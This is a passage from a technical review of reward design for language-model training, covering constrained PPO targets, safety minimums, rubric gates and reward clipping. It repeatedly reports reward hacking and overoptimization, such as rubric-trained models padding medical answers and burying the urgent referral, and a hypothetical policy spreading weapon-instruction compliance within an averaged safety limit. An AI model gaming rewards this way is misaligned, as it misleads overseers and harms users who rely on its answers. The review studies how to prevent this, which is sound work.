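*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes a similar penalty on single responses, called reward folding. It reflects any score above a threshold to the same distance below it, so a response two points over earns the same as one two points under. The experimenters set the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores among the target model's own texts. This avoids a search through many training runs, but it requires a model that already writes the way the developer wants.

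### Results

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the two methods that minimized KL divergence, had higher evaluation scores than PPO, PPO-SAT and All-PPO, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end of training. Each method had five runs of 128,000 steps. PPO and PPO-SAT used the best weights from ten tuning runs each. Finding the proxy points also took ten runs, so the constrained methods' higher scores did not come from extra tuning.

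The components mostly behaved as the objectives required, staying below their targets under All-PPO and close to them under ξ-PPO. Under μ-PPO they met their minimums, but the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point, which Moskovitz and colleagues suggest may explain the slightly lower final score. Once a component reaches its minimum, the objective no longer pushes it up directly, but optimizing the other components can still raise it.

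All-PPO seems to have been unstable. Its objective is contradictory, because it maximizes the same scores it has to hold down, and its multipliers swung widely during training. Such swings are a general weakness of the loop. A multiplier keeps rising while its component is below target, so it can be at its highest just as the component reaches the target, and the component then overshoots. The multiplier then falls until the component drops below the target again. Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all of training settles, and only under simplifying assumptions. Swings are worse when a target lies in the middle of a reward's range, where proxy points usually lie.

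Moving the targets in either direction made ξ-PPO worse. With targets 10% lower, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the policy reached them sooner and could start moving back towards the reference policy, but it levelled off lower. With targets 10% higher, the KL term failed to restrain training, and the policy overoptimized the components. Under the weighting rule, the multiplier stays high if the policy never reaches a target, so training becomes ordinary maximization and the target provides no protection. In the runs that maximized METEOR alone, the score moved only from roughly 0.18 to 0.23, and a target 10% higher is about 0.25. Ten per cent is a large change on this scale, so the comparison doesn't show how much a smaller error would hurt performance.

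Targets from the fitted surface also worked better than targets from each component's separate peak, which supports the argument about correlation.

When Moskovitz and colleagues trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times the usual length, with three seeds each, ξ-PPO's performance held up better and the gap between the methods widened. But one ξ-PPO run became unstable after about twice the usual length. Its METEOR score dropped below the target, and its evaluation score fell with it.

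Some of the advantage over PPO may come from changing the weights during training, whether or not targets guide the changes. Moskovitz and colleagues themselves credit the joint adjustment of policy and weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports better trade-offs than fixed weights across several algorithms, datasets and models. Its method has no target levels and moves weight towards whichever objective has the most room to improve. *SAW* (2026) also has no targets and sets weights from how much each reward varies within a batch relative to its average. Comparing ξ-PPO at the proxy points with ξ-PPO at shifted targets therefore gives better evidence for targets than comparing it with PPO, because the weights adapt in both cases and only the targets differ.

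### Finding the targets in a single run

Ten preliminary runs would take a lot of compute for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also tried adjusting the targets during training with Nelder-Mead, a 1965 search method that needs only a function's values, not its slope.

For two components, the search keeps three pairs of targets. ξ-PPO trains towards each pair, and the experimenter measures the evaluation score when the policy reaches it. The search then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the pairs of intent and METEOR targets are (0.42, 0.19), (0.46, 0.20) and (0.44, 0.22), and the first does worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.21), so the new pair is (0.48, 0.23). If the new pair beats all the others, the search tries one further in the same direction. If the new pair is no better than the worst pair, the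 search tries one closer to the midpoint, and if that fails, it moves the other pairs closer to the best one.

The search reduced wasted training in three ways. It started near the reference policy's own scores, because random starting targets were often impossible to reach together, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. It stopped training on a pair of targets after an eighth of the total training steps. If a new pair was within 5% of one already tried, it reused the earlier measurement.

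This version, NM-PPO, performed strongly in one run of 256,000 steps, whereas ten preliminary runs and a final run at the usual length take about 1.4 million steps. Some searches found the best point on the fitted surface, but at least one ended at a lower peak. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable targets was small, so the starting pairs may already have included a reasonable one.

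A further experiment added a third component, BLEU, which also measures word overlap. NM-PPO again beat PPO, using a third of the total training steps. But BLEU was one of the six metrics used to compute the evaluation score, so one of the components was part of the true reward. The result is therefore weak evidence that the search would work with three independent proxies.

### Limits of the GPT-2 experiments

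Every version of the method needs some access to true reward, either to fit the surface or to guide the search. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training occasionally to consult human raters or an AI judge. A developer who can do this could also use the ratings to decide when to stop training. The case for using targets instead is that different components can reach their proxy points at different times, so no single stopping time suits them all.

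The experiments used a very small model by current standards, only two or three component rewards, and no human ratings. The evaluation score was a poor guide to conversation quality. In one transcript, a speaker is upset about being rejected by New York University, and the real reply expresses sympathy. ξ-PPO's reply, "What did you do?", scored 0.65. PPO-SAT's reply, a question about whether something had happened to the speaker, scored 0.62, though most people would probably find it kinder.

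The same evaluation score was also used to choose the targets and to judge the results. This was fair to PPO, whose weights were chosen with the same score, but targets that work for one measure of quality may not work for another. The surface describes policies that PPO reached without a KL term. ξ-PPO trains differently and could reach the same component scores with different text, so the surface's prediction might be wrong for it.

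### A test with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO on a larger model as a baseline for their own method. They call their implementation Constrained PPO, and it uses one learned reward model in place of the text metrics. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. A gold reward model with eight billion parameters, trained on 57,000 pairs of responses, stood in for true reward. They used its judgements on 30,000 examples to train three proxy reward models, with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters.

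Dai and colleagues set the target by running PPO several times without a KL penalty, noting where gold reward began to fall, and choosing the most cautious estimate. They also replaced tanh with clipping between −1 and 1, because their runs had relatively few training steps and tanh kept the multipliers high for too long after the policy had reached its target.

Constrained PPO kept proxy reward near the target, but gold reward continued to change. Its response lengths also varied more erratically than those of any other method compared. Dai and colleagues conclude that proxy reward alone may not be enough to identify where overoptimization begins.

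Another of their measurements suggests why. In three runs of standard PPO, they checked how often the proxy and gold models agreed on whether a response was better than the original model's. The models agreed 72% to 76% of the time on responses made entirely of tokens that the reward model's training data made plausible, but only 58% to 62% of the time on responses with at least one implausible token. Guessing would give 50%. The share of responses with implausible tokens grew during training. The same average proxy reward can therefore come from text that the reward model scores fairly reliably or from text that it scores unreliably, and a target for the average doesn't distinguish between them.

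Dai and colleagues' method assigns a very low value to any token whose predicted probability in the reward model's training data is below about one in 10,000. This restrains the policy where the reward model's score is unreliable, whether that score is high or low. The method achieved the highest gold reward with all three proxy models.

This experiment is the most direct replication of ξ-PPO, and it is evidence against the idea that holding proxy reward at its proxy point also holds true reward at its peak. It is weaker evidence about balancing several components, the method's original purpose, because it used only one. The drift in gold reward may also reflect unfinished training. Once training converges, the KL term should select one policy among those that meet the target, and Dai and colleagues attribute some of the instability to the Lagrangian approach. They ran another experiment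 in which GPT-4o imitated human judges, but did not include Constrained PPO in it.

### Later uses of the loop

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a version of the loop in which the final policy provably converges, a guarantee that Moskovitz and colleagues lacked. Zhang et al., in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, prove that alternating between policy and multiplier updates can find the best policy that meets the constraints, up to an error that depends on which policies the network can represent. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, with GRPO, adding up the rewards before normalizing them makes each multiplier's effect depend on the others. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies whenever average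 cost exceeds a limit.

Several recent applications use the loop only to keep a component from falling too low, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues also wanted to keep components from rising too high. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes a version that shortens a model's written reasoning while keeping its accuracy within a set tolerance of the reference policy's. At every step, both models answer the same problems. If the reference policy solves 80% of them and the tolerance is two percentage points, the target is 78%. Whenever the trained model falls below the target, the multiplier rises and gives accuracy more weight relative to length. A target relative to the reference policy has a clear meaning, unlike a fixed score from a reward model. It also requires no search for a proxy point, because higher accuracy is not harmful in itself.

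*HIPO* (2026) similarly maximizes usefulness to the user while keeping compliance with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, above a threshold.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reports how closely such a procedure can meet its target. In the experiment, a policy that chooses between two candidate responses was trained to maximize a learned safety score while keeping average helpfulness at or above −0.647. The starting policy averaged −0.887 for helpfulness and −1.900 for safety. After training, helpfulness on the training data was −0.648, which missed the target by less than 0.001, and safety had risen to −1.603. On test data, helpfulness was −0.629, above the minimum. Because learned reward models supplied both scores, the experiment shows that the procedure can meet a target but does not establish whether people would find answers at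 that level helpful enough.

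## Minimum standards for safety and for rubric criteria

Under a minimum standard, training maximizes one quality only while another stays above a set level. Meta applied this idea to safety early, training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for its 2023 model Llama 2. A response normally received its helpfulness score, but if its safety score fell below a cut-off, it received the safety score instead, so making a dangerous answer more helpful did not increase its reward.

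Safe RLHF, also from 2023, uses a cost model to score how harmful each response is. Training maximizes helpfulness while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average harm score under a limit.

### Why an average is a weak standard

Llama 2's cut-off applies to each response, whereas Safe RLHF's limit applies to an average, so some responses can offset others. If the limit is zero and safe answers have negative costs, safe answers to ordinary prompts can offset harmful answers to dangerous ones.

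*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* counts each response as 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the average is the violation rate. An especially safe answer lowers that average no more than any other answer that follows the rules. But the policy can still concentrate its violations where they bring the most reward. If the limit is 1% and 2% of prompts ask for weapon instructions, the policy could comply with half of those requests and stay within the limit.

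The multiplier encourages this because it falls whenever the violation rate is below the limit. One of the paper's experiments trained an agent to reach a goal on a small grid, with 1% limits on both stepping in lava and running its battery low. Both violation rates rose towards 1% as the multipliers adjusted. This is the right solution to the problem as stated, but a developer who meant 1% as a worst case would get 1% as the normal rate.

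A stricter version sets a limit for each prompt, with a separate multiplier, so that safe answers about cookery cannot offset harmful answers about weapons. Compliance with these limits is hard to measure, because a typical group of eight samples barely distinguishes a policy that breaks a rule 5% of the time from one that breaks it 1% of the time. The first will produce no violations in about 66% of such groups, and the second in about 92%. Safe responses can also still offset an unsafe response to the same prompt. Only a rule that applies to each response, like Llama 2's cut-off, prevents offsetting altogether.

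### How normalization distorts the multipliers

GRPO creates a further problem for constraints. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If a method adds constraints in the obvious way, by combining the reward and the costs using the current multipliers and then normalizing the total, a component that varies more within the group has more influence, whatever its multiplier.

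Suppose one response in a group of eight breaks a safety rule, which gives the safety cost a standard deviation of 0.33, while helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1. With weights of 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for helpfulness, the two count about equally, because 0.75 × 0.33 and 0.25 × 1 are both about 0.25. The weights were meant to make safety count three times as much. In another group, where helpfulness has a standard deviation of only 0.1, safety would count ten times as much. The multiplier loop relies on a higher multiplier meaning stronger enforcement, but here the strength also depends on which responses the policy sampled.

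Constrained GRPO, the paper's proposed method, normalizes each component separately and then combines the advantages. Every component then has the same spread, so weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a ratio of three to one. However, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies rare events, and the single violation in the example ends up 2.6 standard deviations from the group's average. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained problem, but justifies it on the grounds that training is more stable.

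One experiment trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The training rewarded short answers, subject to minimums for correctness, format and giving a whole number.

| Model size | Correct, rewards combined first | Correct, advantages combined | Average length in tokens, rewards combined first | Average length in tokens, advantages combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
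| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 247 | 293 |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 335 | 350 |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 120 | 257 |

Combining the rewards first made the largest model give very short answers at the expense of correctness, which the minimum should have prevented. At this size, PPO with multipliers did slightly better than Constrained GRPO, with 89.1% correct, but it did much worse at the two smaller sizes.

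A driving experiment with a three-billion-parameter vision-language model set minimums of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying within the drivable area and driving in the correct direction. Combining advantages raised the overall driving score from 0.743 to 0.774 on real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on harder synthetic ones. Better-behaved multipliers brought the policy closer to the minimums, but it still stayed within the drivable area in only 92.8% of the real test scenes.

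Lagrange multipliers don't always protect the harder objective. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine methods, including a Lagrangian one, for combining accuracy, brevity and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while answers became shorter and clearer. The same training usually improved all three on Qwen3-1.7B.

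Lu and Jiang argue that a small training step improves an objective only if responses that score well on it also tend to have a high combined score. If correct answers are usually long and brevity dominates the combined score, training makes correct answers rarer. Their method raises an objective's weight when the covariance between its score and the combined score falls below a target. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the method ended with 43.5% accuracy, compared with 35.8% under fixed weights, though its accuracy still declined from its peak.

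### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI found a way to apply a safety standard to each response without a multiplier. Its earlier reasoning models learned to comply with or refuse a request depending on the user's apparent intent. This worked badly for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

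Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model gives the response a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with the content policy and 0 means a severe or definite violation. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by refusing with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. Invented scores for replies to a risky request show how the product works.

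| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General advice only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The first reply scores 0 however helpful it is, and safe answers to other prompts can't make up for it. The product also rewards replies that improve on a bare refusal. But the borderline reply scores slightly higher than the fully safe one, so the product sets a strict minimum only against violations with a safety score of 0. For milder violations, greater helpfulness can make up for lower safety, and how much borderline content this permits depends on how steeply the safety score falls with severity.

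OpenAI tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. It compared two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The new training improved safety on prompts with both benign and harmful uses, and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Much of that gain is to be expected, because a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on the scale and safety education gets a higher one.

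Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's content policy, also favored the new model. They rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and its failures were milder. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The difference between released models was larger. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but the two models also differ in many other ways. Even the controlled comparison changed the supervised examples along with the reward, so its results support the training method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

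### How easy criteria offset an essential one

Rubric rewards need minimum standards for the same reason safety rewards do. Developers usually score a response by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the total weight. Suppose a patient describes symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to telling the patient to call an ambulance, and 2 to each of four easy items, such as advising the patient to rest or to arrange a follow-up appointment.

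| Answer | Weighted sum | Sum with a gate on the essential criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance advice and one easy item | 7/13 = 0.54 | 0.54 |
| All four easy items, no ambulance advice | 8/13 = 0.62 | 0 |

The dangerous answer scores higher under the weighted sum. Raising the essential criterion's weight above 8, the total weight of the others, would make every answer that recommends an ambulance score higher than every answer that doesn't. But answers without that recommendation would still get more reward for each easy criterion they met, so a model that seldom recommends an ambulance could increase its reward by adding tips about rest.

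The rubric-writing guidance in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) classifies criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfalls, and states that omitting an essential one "invalidates the response". A weighted sum doesn't enforce this rule, because a response can make up the lost points on other criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised its score on the detailed criteria of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a 10,900-character answer that failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the original model's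 medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

The incentive was visible before training. The experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase did.

Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Answers 42% shorter scored 27.1 on the physician criteria, and changing the weights left the score at 25.3. A KL penalty restored the score only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes a similar reversal to rubrics that leave out important failures. The way criteria are combined matters too. In the medical experiment, keeping the criteria's wording but grouping them so that all those in a group had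 to be met raised the score from 26.0 to 34.9.

The paper's full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description with a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, with a score of 35.0 on the detailed criteria. Grouping makes the value of meeting one criterion depend on how often the policy meets the others in its group. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria that the policy meets independently. If it meets two of them 90% of the time each, meeting the third more often raises the expected reward 2.4 times as much as under a plain sum. If it meets those two only 20% of the time each, the same improvement raises the reward about an eighth as much as under the sum, so the policy gains little by adding isolated fragments.

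Strict all-or-nothing scoring was not essential. A model trained with a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score reached 36.7, and one trained with a partial-credit version of ProRubric reached 36.3. All of these models scored far below the untrained model's 54.1, because added material still earned reward across groups. Supervised training on example answers from the same rubric dataset reached 66.3, so imitation worked better for this quality than any of the rubric rewards.

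### Gates on essential criteria

A gate sets the reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by 0 if the response breaks any of its rules against reward hacking, and by 1 otherwise. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed violation of a pitfall criterion cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that allows one partial success on the essential criteria. Scores run from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise the reward is the weighted sum of the scores, so additional criteria count only if the response passes the gate.

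Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group before applying the gate, because many responses may score close to the maximum and the differences between them would otherwise have little effect. If every response passes a criterion and their scores are 0.92, 0.96 and 1, the stretched scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This makes the gate partly relative, so the standard rises as the policy improves. A response that scores 0.92 on two essential criteria can earn nothing if other responses to the prompt score 1 on both, although it would pass if every response scored 0.92.

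Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, on three datasets. Its average over 15 visual benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2 with their gated reward, and to between 76.4 and 77.4 with a pass/fail reward for the final answer. Their method also changed how the reward model checked answers and added credit for intermediate steps, so the gate's own contribution is unknown. For both methods, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks, which makes the trained scores somewhat optimistic.

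Direct comparisons with weighted sums are less favourable to gates. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, trained three Qwen models and averaged their results on six benchmarks. Models trained with a veto on hard rules scored 3.3 to 4.3 points lower than those trained with an equally weighted sum. A rule that emphasized each response's lowest-scoring criterion also did worse than the sum. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, compared hard gates with sums on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. Gates averaged 64.0 and sums 66.4 with Qwen2.5-7B, and the averages with Llama-3.1-8B were 64.1 and 66.6.

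Judge errors are one likely reason. If a judge correctly recognizes that a response meets an essential criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect response to a rubric with five such criteria has a 23% chance of earning nothing. Gates also leave GRPO no signal when every sampled response fails. In the driving experiment with Constrained GRPO, training directly on a score that drops to zero after any serious violation also lowered performance on real scenes, from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.612.

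Lv and colleagues reduce the credit for a criterion, rather than cancelling it, when another criterion it depends on is not met. Suppose a judge gives a 90% probability that a response uses evidence well, but only a 30% probability that its facts are right. Good use of evidence depends strongly on correct facts, so their method keeps only 20% of the credit if the facts are wrong. The adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. A plain sum would use 0.9, and a gate that required a probability of at least 50% for the facts would use 0. The discounted version averaged 72.6 with Qwen2.5-7B and 73.9 with Llama-3.1-8B, well above both alternatives.

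These averages may still understate the benefit of a gate. HealthBench, which appears in both comparisons, scores answers on many detailed criteria. The medical experiment above showed that such a score can rise while the central decision gets worse. A developer who cares most about a few essential failures would need to measure them separately.

### Shifting weight towards unmet criteria

A softer alternative reduces the reward for criteria that responses already satisfy. One way is to give diminishing returns within each criterion. Under a plain sum, a response that scores 9 and 1 on two criteria ties with one that scores 5 on both. If the reward is instead the sum of the scores' square roots, the balanced response earns about 4.5 and the uneven one earns 4.

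Focal Reward, the method of Huang and colleagues, changes the criteria's weights during training. For each group of eight responses, it averages the scores on each criterion, giving more influence to the responses with the highest overall rewards. It divides this average by the maximum score to get the criterion's saturation P, between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)² and rescales all the weights to keep their total constant. For example, if fluency has a saturation of 0.9 and following the requested role-play format has 0.4, the factors are about 0.01 and 0.36. If the two criteria started with equal weights, the format criterion now has about 36 times the weight of fluency.

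Across six benchmarks, this raised the average score over the best fixed method by 2.2 points with Qwen2.5-7B, 1.4 with Qwen3-8B and 2.5 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the smallest model on general prompts, the pass rate on criteria that were hard before training was 47.4%, compared with 39.2% under fixed weights. The pass rate on easy criteria hardly changed, and responses were a fifth shorter. Calculating the weights once and then freezing them brought no gain over equal weights, so the improvement depended on adjusting them continually.

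Headroom is a poor measure of importance, though. A criterion may stay unmet because it is vital and difficult, or because the judge can't score it reliably, and the formula raises its weight in both cases. The formula also sets no minimum, so a safety criterion that responses meet 95% of the time would lose most of its weight, even if the failures in the other 5% were unacceptable.

Another kind of saturation limits how much a single criterion can contribute to the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that score each criterion by how much more likely they are to answer "yes" than "no". Some criteria produce much more extreme scores than others. Suppose response A meets three criteria and scores 5 on each, while response B meets only one and scores 22, −3 and −3. B ranks higher, with an average of 5.3 against A's 5.0, even though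 it meets fewer criteria.

Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, pools all the scores for the group and divides them into a low cluster and a high cluster. It then clips every score to the interval between the two clusters' medians, which here are −3 and 5. B's score of 22 becomes 5 and B's average falls to −0.3, so A wins. The method recalculates the interval for each group without labelled data.

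Fan and colleagues used the method to train Mistral-7B on writing prompts, with three random seeds. The model's score on WritingBench, where a separate model grades the responses, rose from 43.3 to 52.2. It rose to only 45.8 when they trained on the unclipped scores, and to 48.5 when they converted the scores to probabilities. The clipped and unclipped runs differed only in the clipping, so this is fairly direct evidence that the ceiling helped.

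Clipping with equal weights makes the reward closer to a count of the criteria met, which suits a writing rubric whose criteria matter about equally. In the heart-attack example, however, it would favour the answer that meets four easy criteria over the one that includes advice to call an ambulance.

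## Clipping, ceilings and saturating rewards

Researchers limited rewards in reinforcement learning before they applied it to language models, though for a different reason. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an agent that learned seven Atari games with the same network and settings. Point values vary widely between games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), top scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Because of this variation, the 2013 researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. Large rewards cause large prediction errors, which cause large changes to the network, so without clipping, a game with rewards in the thousands would need a much smaller learning rate than one with single-point rewards.

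Clipping prevents the agent from telling large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, but *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that both are worth 1 after clipping. This often did little harm because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes, an agent can do well in many Atari games by collecting as many rewards as it can, regardless of their size.

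Later agents used other methods to keep training stable. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced Pop-Art, which leaves rewards unclipped and rescales the values the network learns to predict to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to quickly shoot down a mothership, which is worth many points. Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games and worse on the other 25.

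*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents on all 57 games at once. Without Pop-Art, the agent's median score was about 60% of human level with reward clipping and close to 0% without it. With Pop-Art, the median was 110% with clipping and 101% without it, so clipping had mostly been making up for poor scaling.

*Observe and Look Further* (2018) instead compressed the totals that the network predicts, using the function

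h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

where ε is a small constant. Ignoring the last term, 10 becomes 2.3 and 100 becomes 9.0, so a larger total still counts for more. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, and that Agent57, the leading agent at the time, used it.

In Atari, the experimenters wanted the agent to raise the game's score, so clipping discarded correct information. It kept training stable, but better scaling made it unnecessary. A reward model's highest scores may be wrong, so clipping them can be useful even when training is already stable.

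### PPO's clipping limits the size of a step

PPO also has a step called clipping, which limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit, and ε is often 0.2.

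With a clipping range of 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and starts at a probability of 10%, the objective stops rising once that probability reaches 12%. The next batch can start from 12% and raise it to 14.4%, and ten such steps would bring it to 62%. Ratio clipping therefore slows the policy's movement towards a high-scoring response but doesn't lower that response's reward, whereas a reward cap removes the incentive to score above the cap, however long training lasts.

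### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a saturating reward from the meaning of a reward model's scores. Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores gives the probability that people prefer one response to the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

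Call a response good if people would prefer it to some benchmark response with score r_ref. The researchers wanted the policy to write what the reference policy writes when its response happens to be good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the probability that the response is good. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies it by exp(reward / β). With β at 1, these are the same if the reward is

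u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

Below the benchmark, this reward rises almost point for point with the raw score. Above it, the reward soon levels off towards zero. If one response beats the benchmark 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by 10, although few readers would notice the difference. Training on the transformed scores multiplies those odds by only 1.01.

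The benchmark has to depend on the prompt, because a reward model's scale has no natural zero and can shift from one prompt to the next. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the helpfulness benchmark at the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt, and the harmlessness benchmark at the score of a stock refusal. Applying the log-sigmoid with a benchmark of zero on every prompt gave worse results than using raw rewards. Subtracting the benchmark without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally.

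The experiments used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with several strengths of KL penalty. At every level of KL divergence, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate over the original model, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge, so the gain didn't come merely from staying closer to the original model. With raw rewards, the policy increasingly formatted its answers as lists or told users to consult a doctor or a lawyer. The transformation reduced both tendencies.

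The transformation also makes it harder for one component reward to offset another. Suppose one response beats the benchmark 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum. After the transformation, each response's scores sum to the logarithm of the product of its two probabilities. That product is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so training with β = 1 favours the first by a factor of 1.8. If the two judgements are independent, each product is the probability that the response beats the benchmark on both measures.

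### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), trains on

σ(r(y) − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a response that the reference policy wrote to the same prompt. The reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the new response is better than the old one. By default they average over ten reference responses, but one worked about as well.

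PAR and the log-sigmoid flatten high scores in nearly the same way but differ on low ones. The table shows how much reward a response gains when its raw score rises by one point.

| Raw score relative to r_ref | Gain under log-sigmoid | Gain under PAR |
|---|---|---|
| From −3 to −2 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| From 3 to 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The log-sigmoid rewards improvement most when responses are very bad, while PAR rewards it most when responses are near the reference score, where training starts.

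Fu and colleagues compared these rewards on Gemma2-2B. They first trained it with supervised learning on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, then ran PPO for one epoch of about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 compared each resulting model with the supervised model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below are corrected for response length, and 50% means no change.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Average response length |
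|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.00% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.10% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.00% | 3,096 |
| Standardized by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum (min-max) | 66.98% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 1,207 |

A win rate near zero means training ruined the model. For example, when a user asked for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace, a policy trained on raw scores produced a string of jargon that began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads".

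The table mainly measures how well each reward maintains performance when training runs too long. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less from it. Its advantage appears in longer training: during a second epoch, the PAR policy's win rate stayed high while the min-max policy's fell.

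The reward model's predicted probability that a response beat the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above r_ref. Above that, higher scores were a poor guide to quality. PAR gives little extra reward in much of this range, which may explain why flattening helps.

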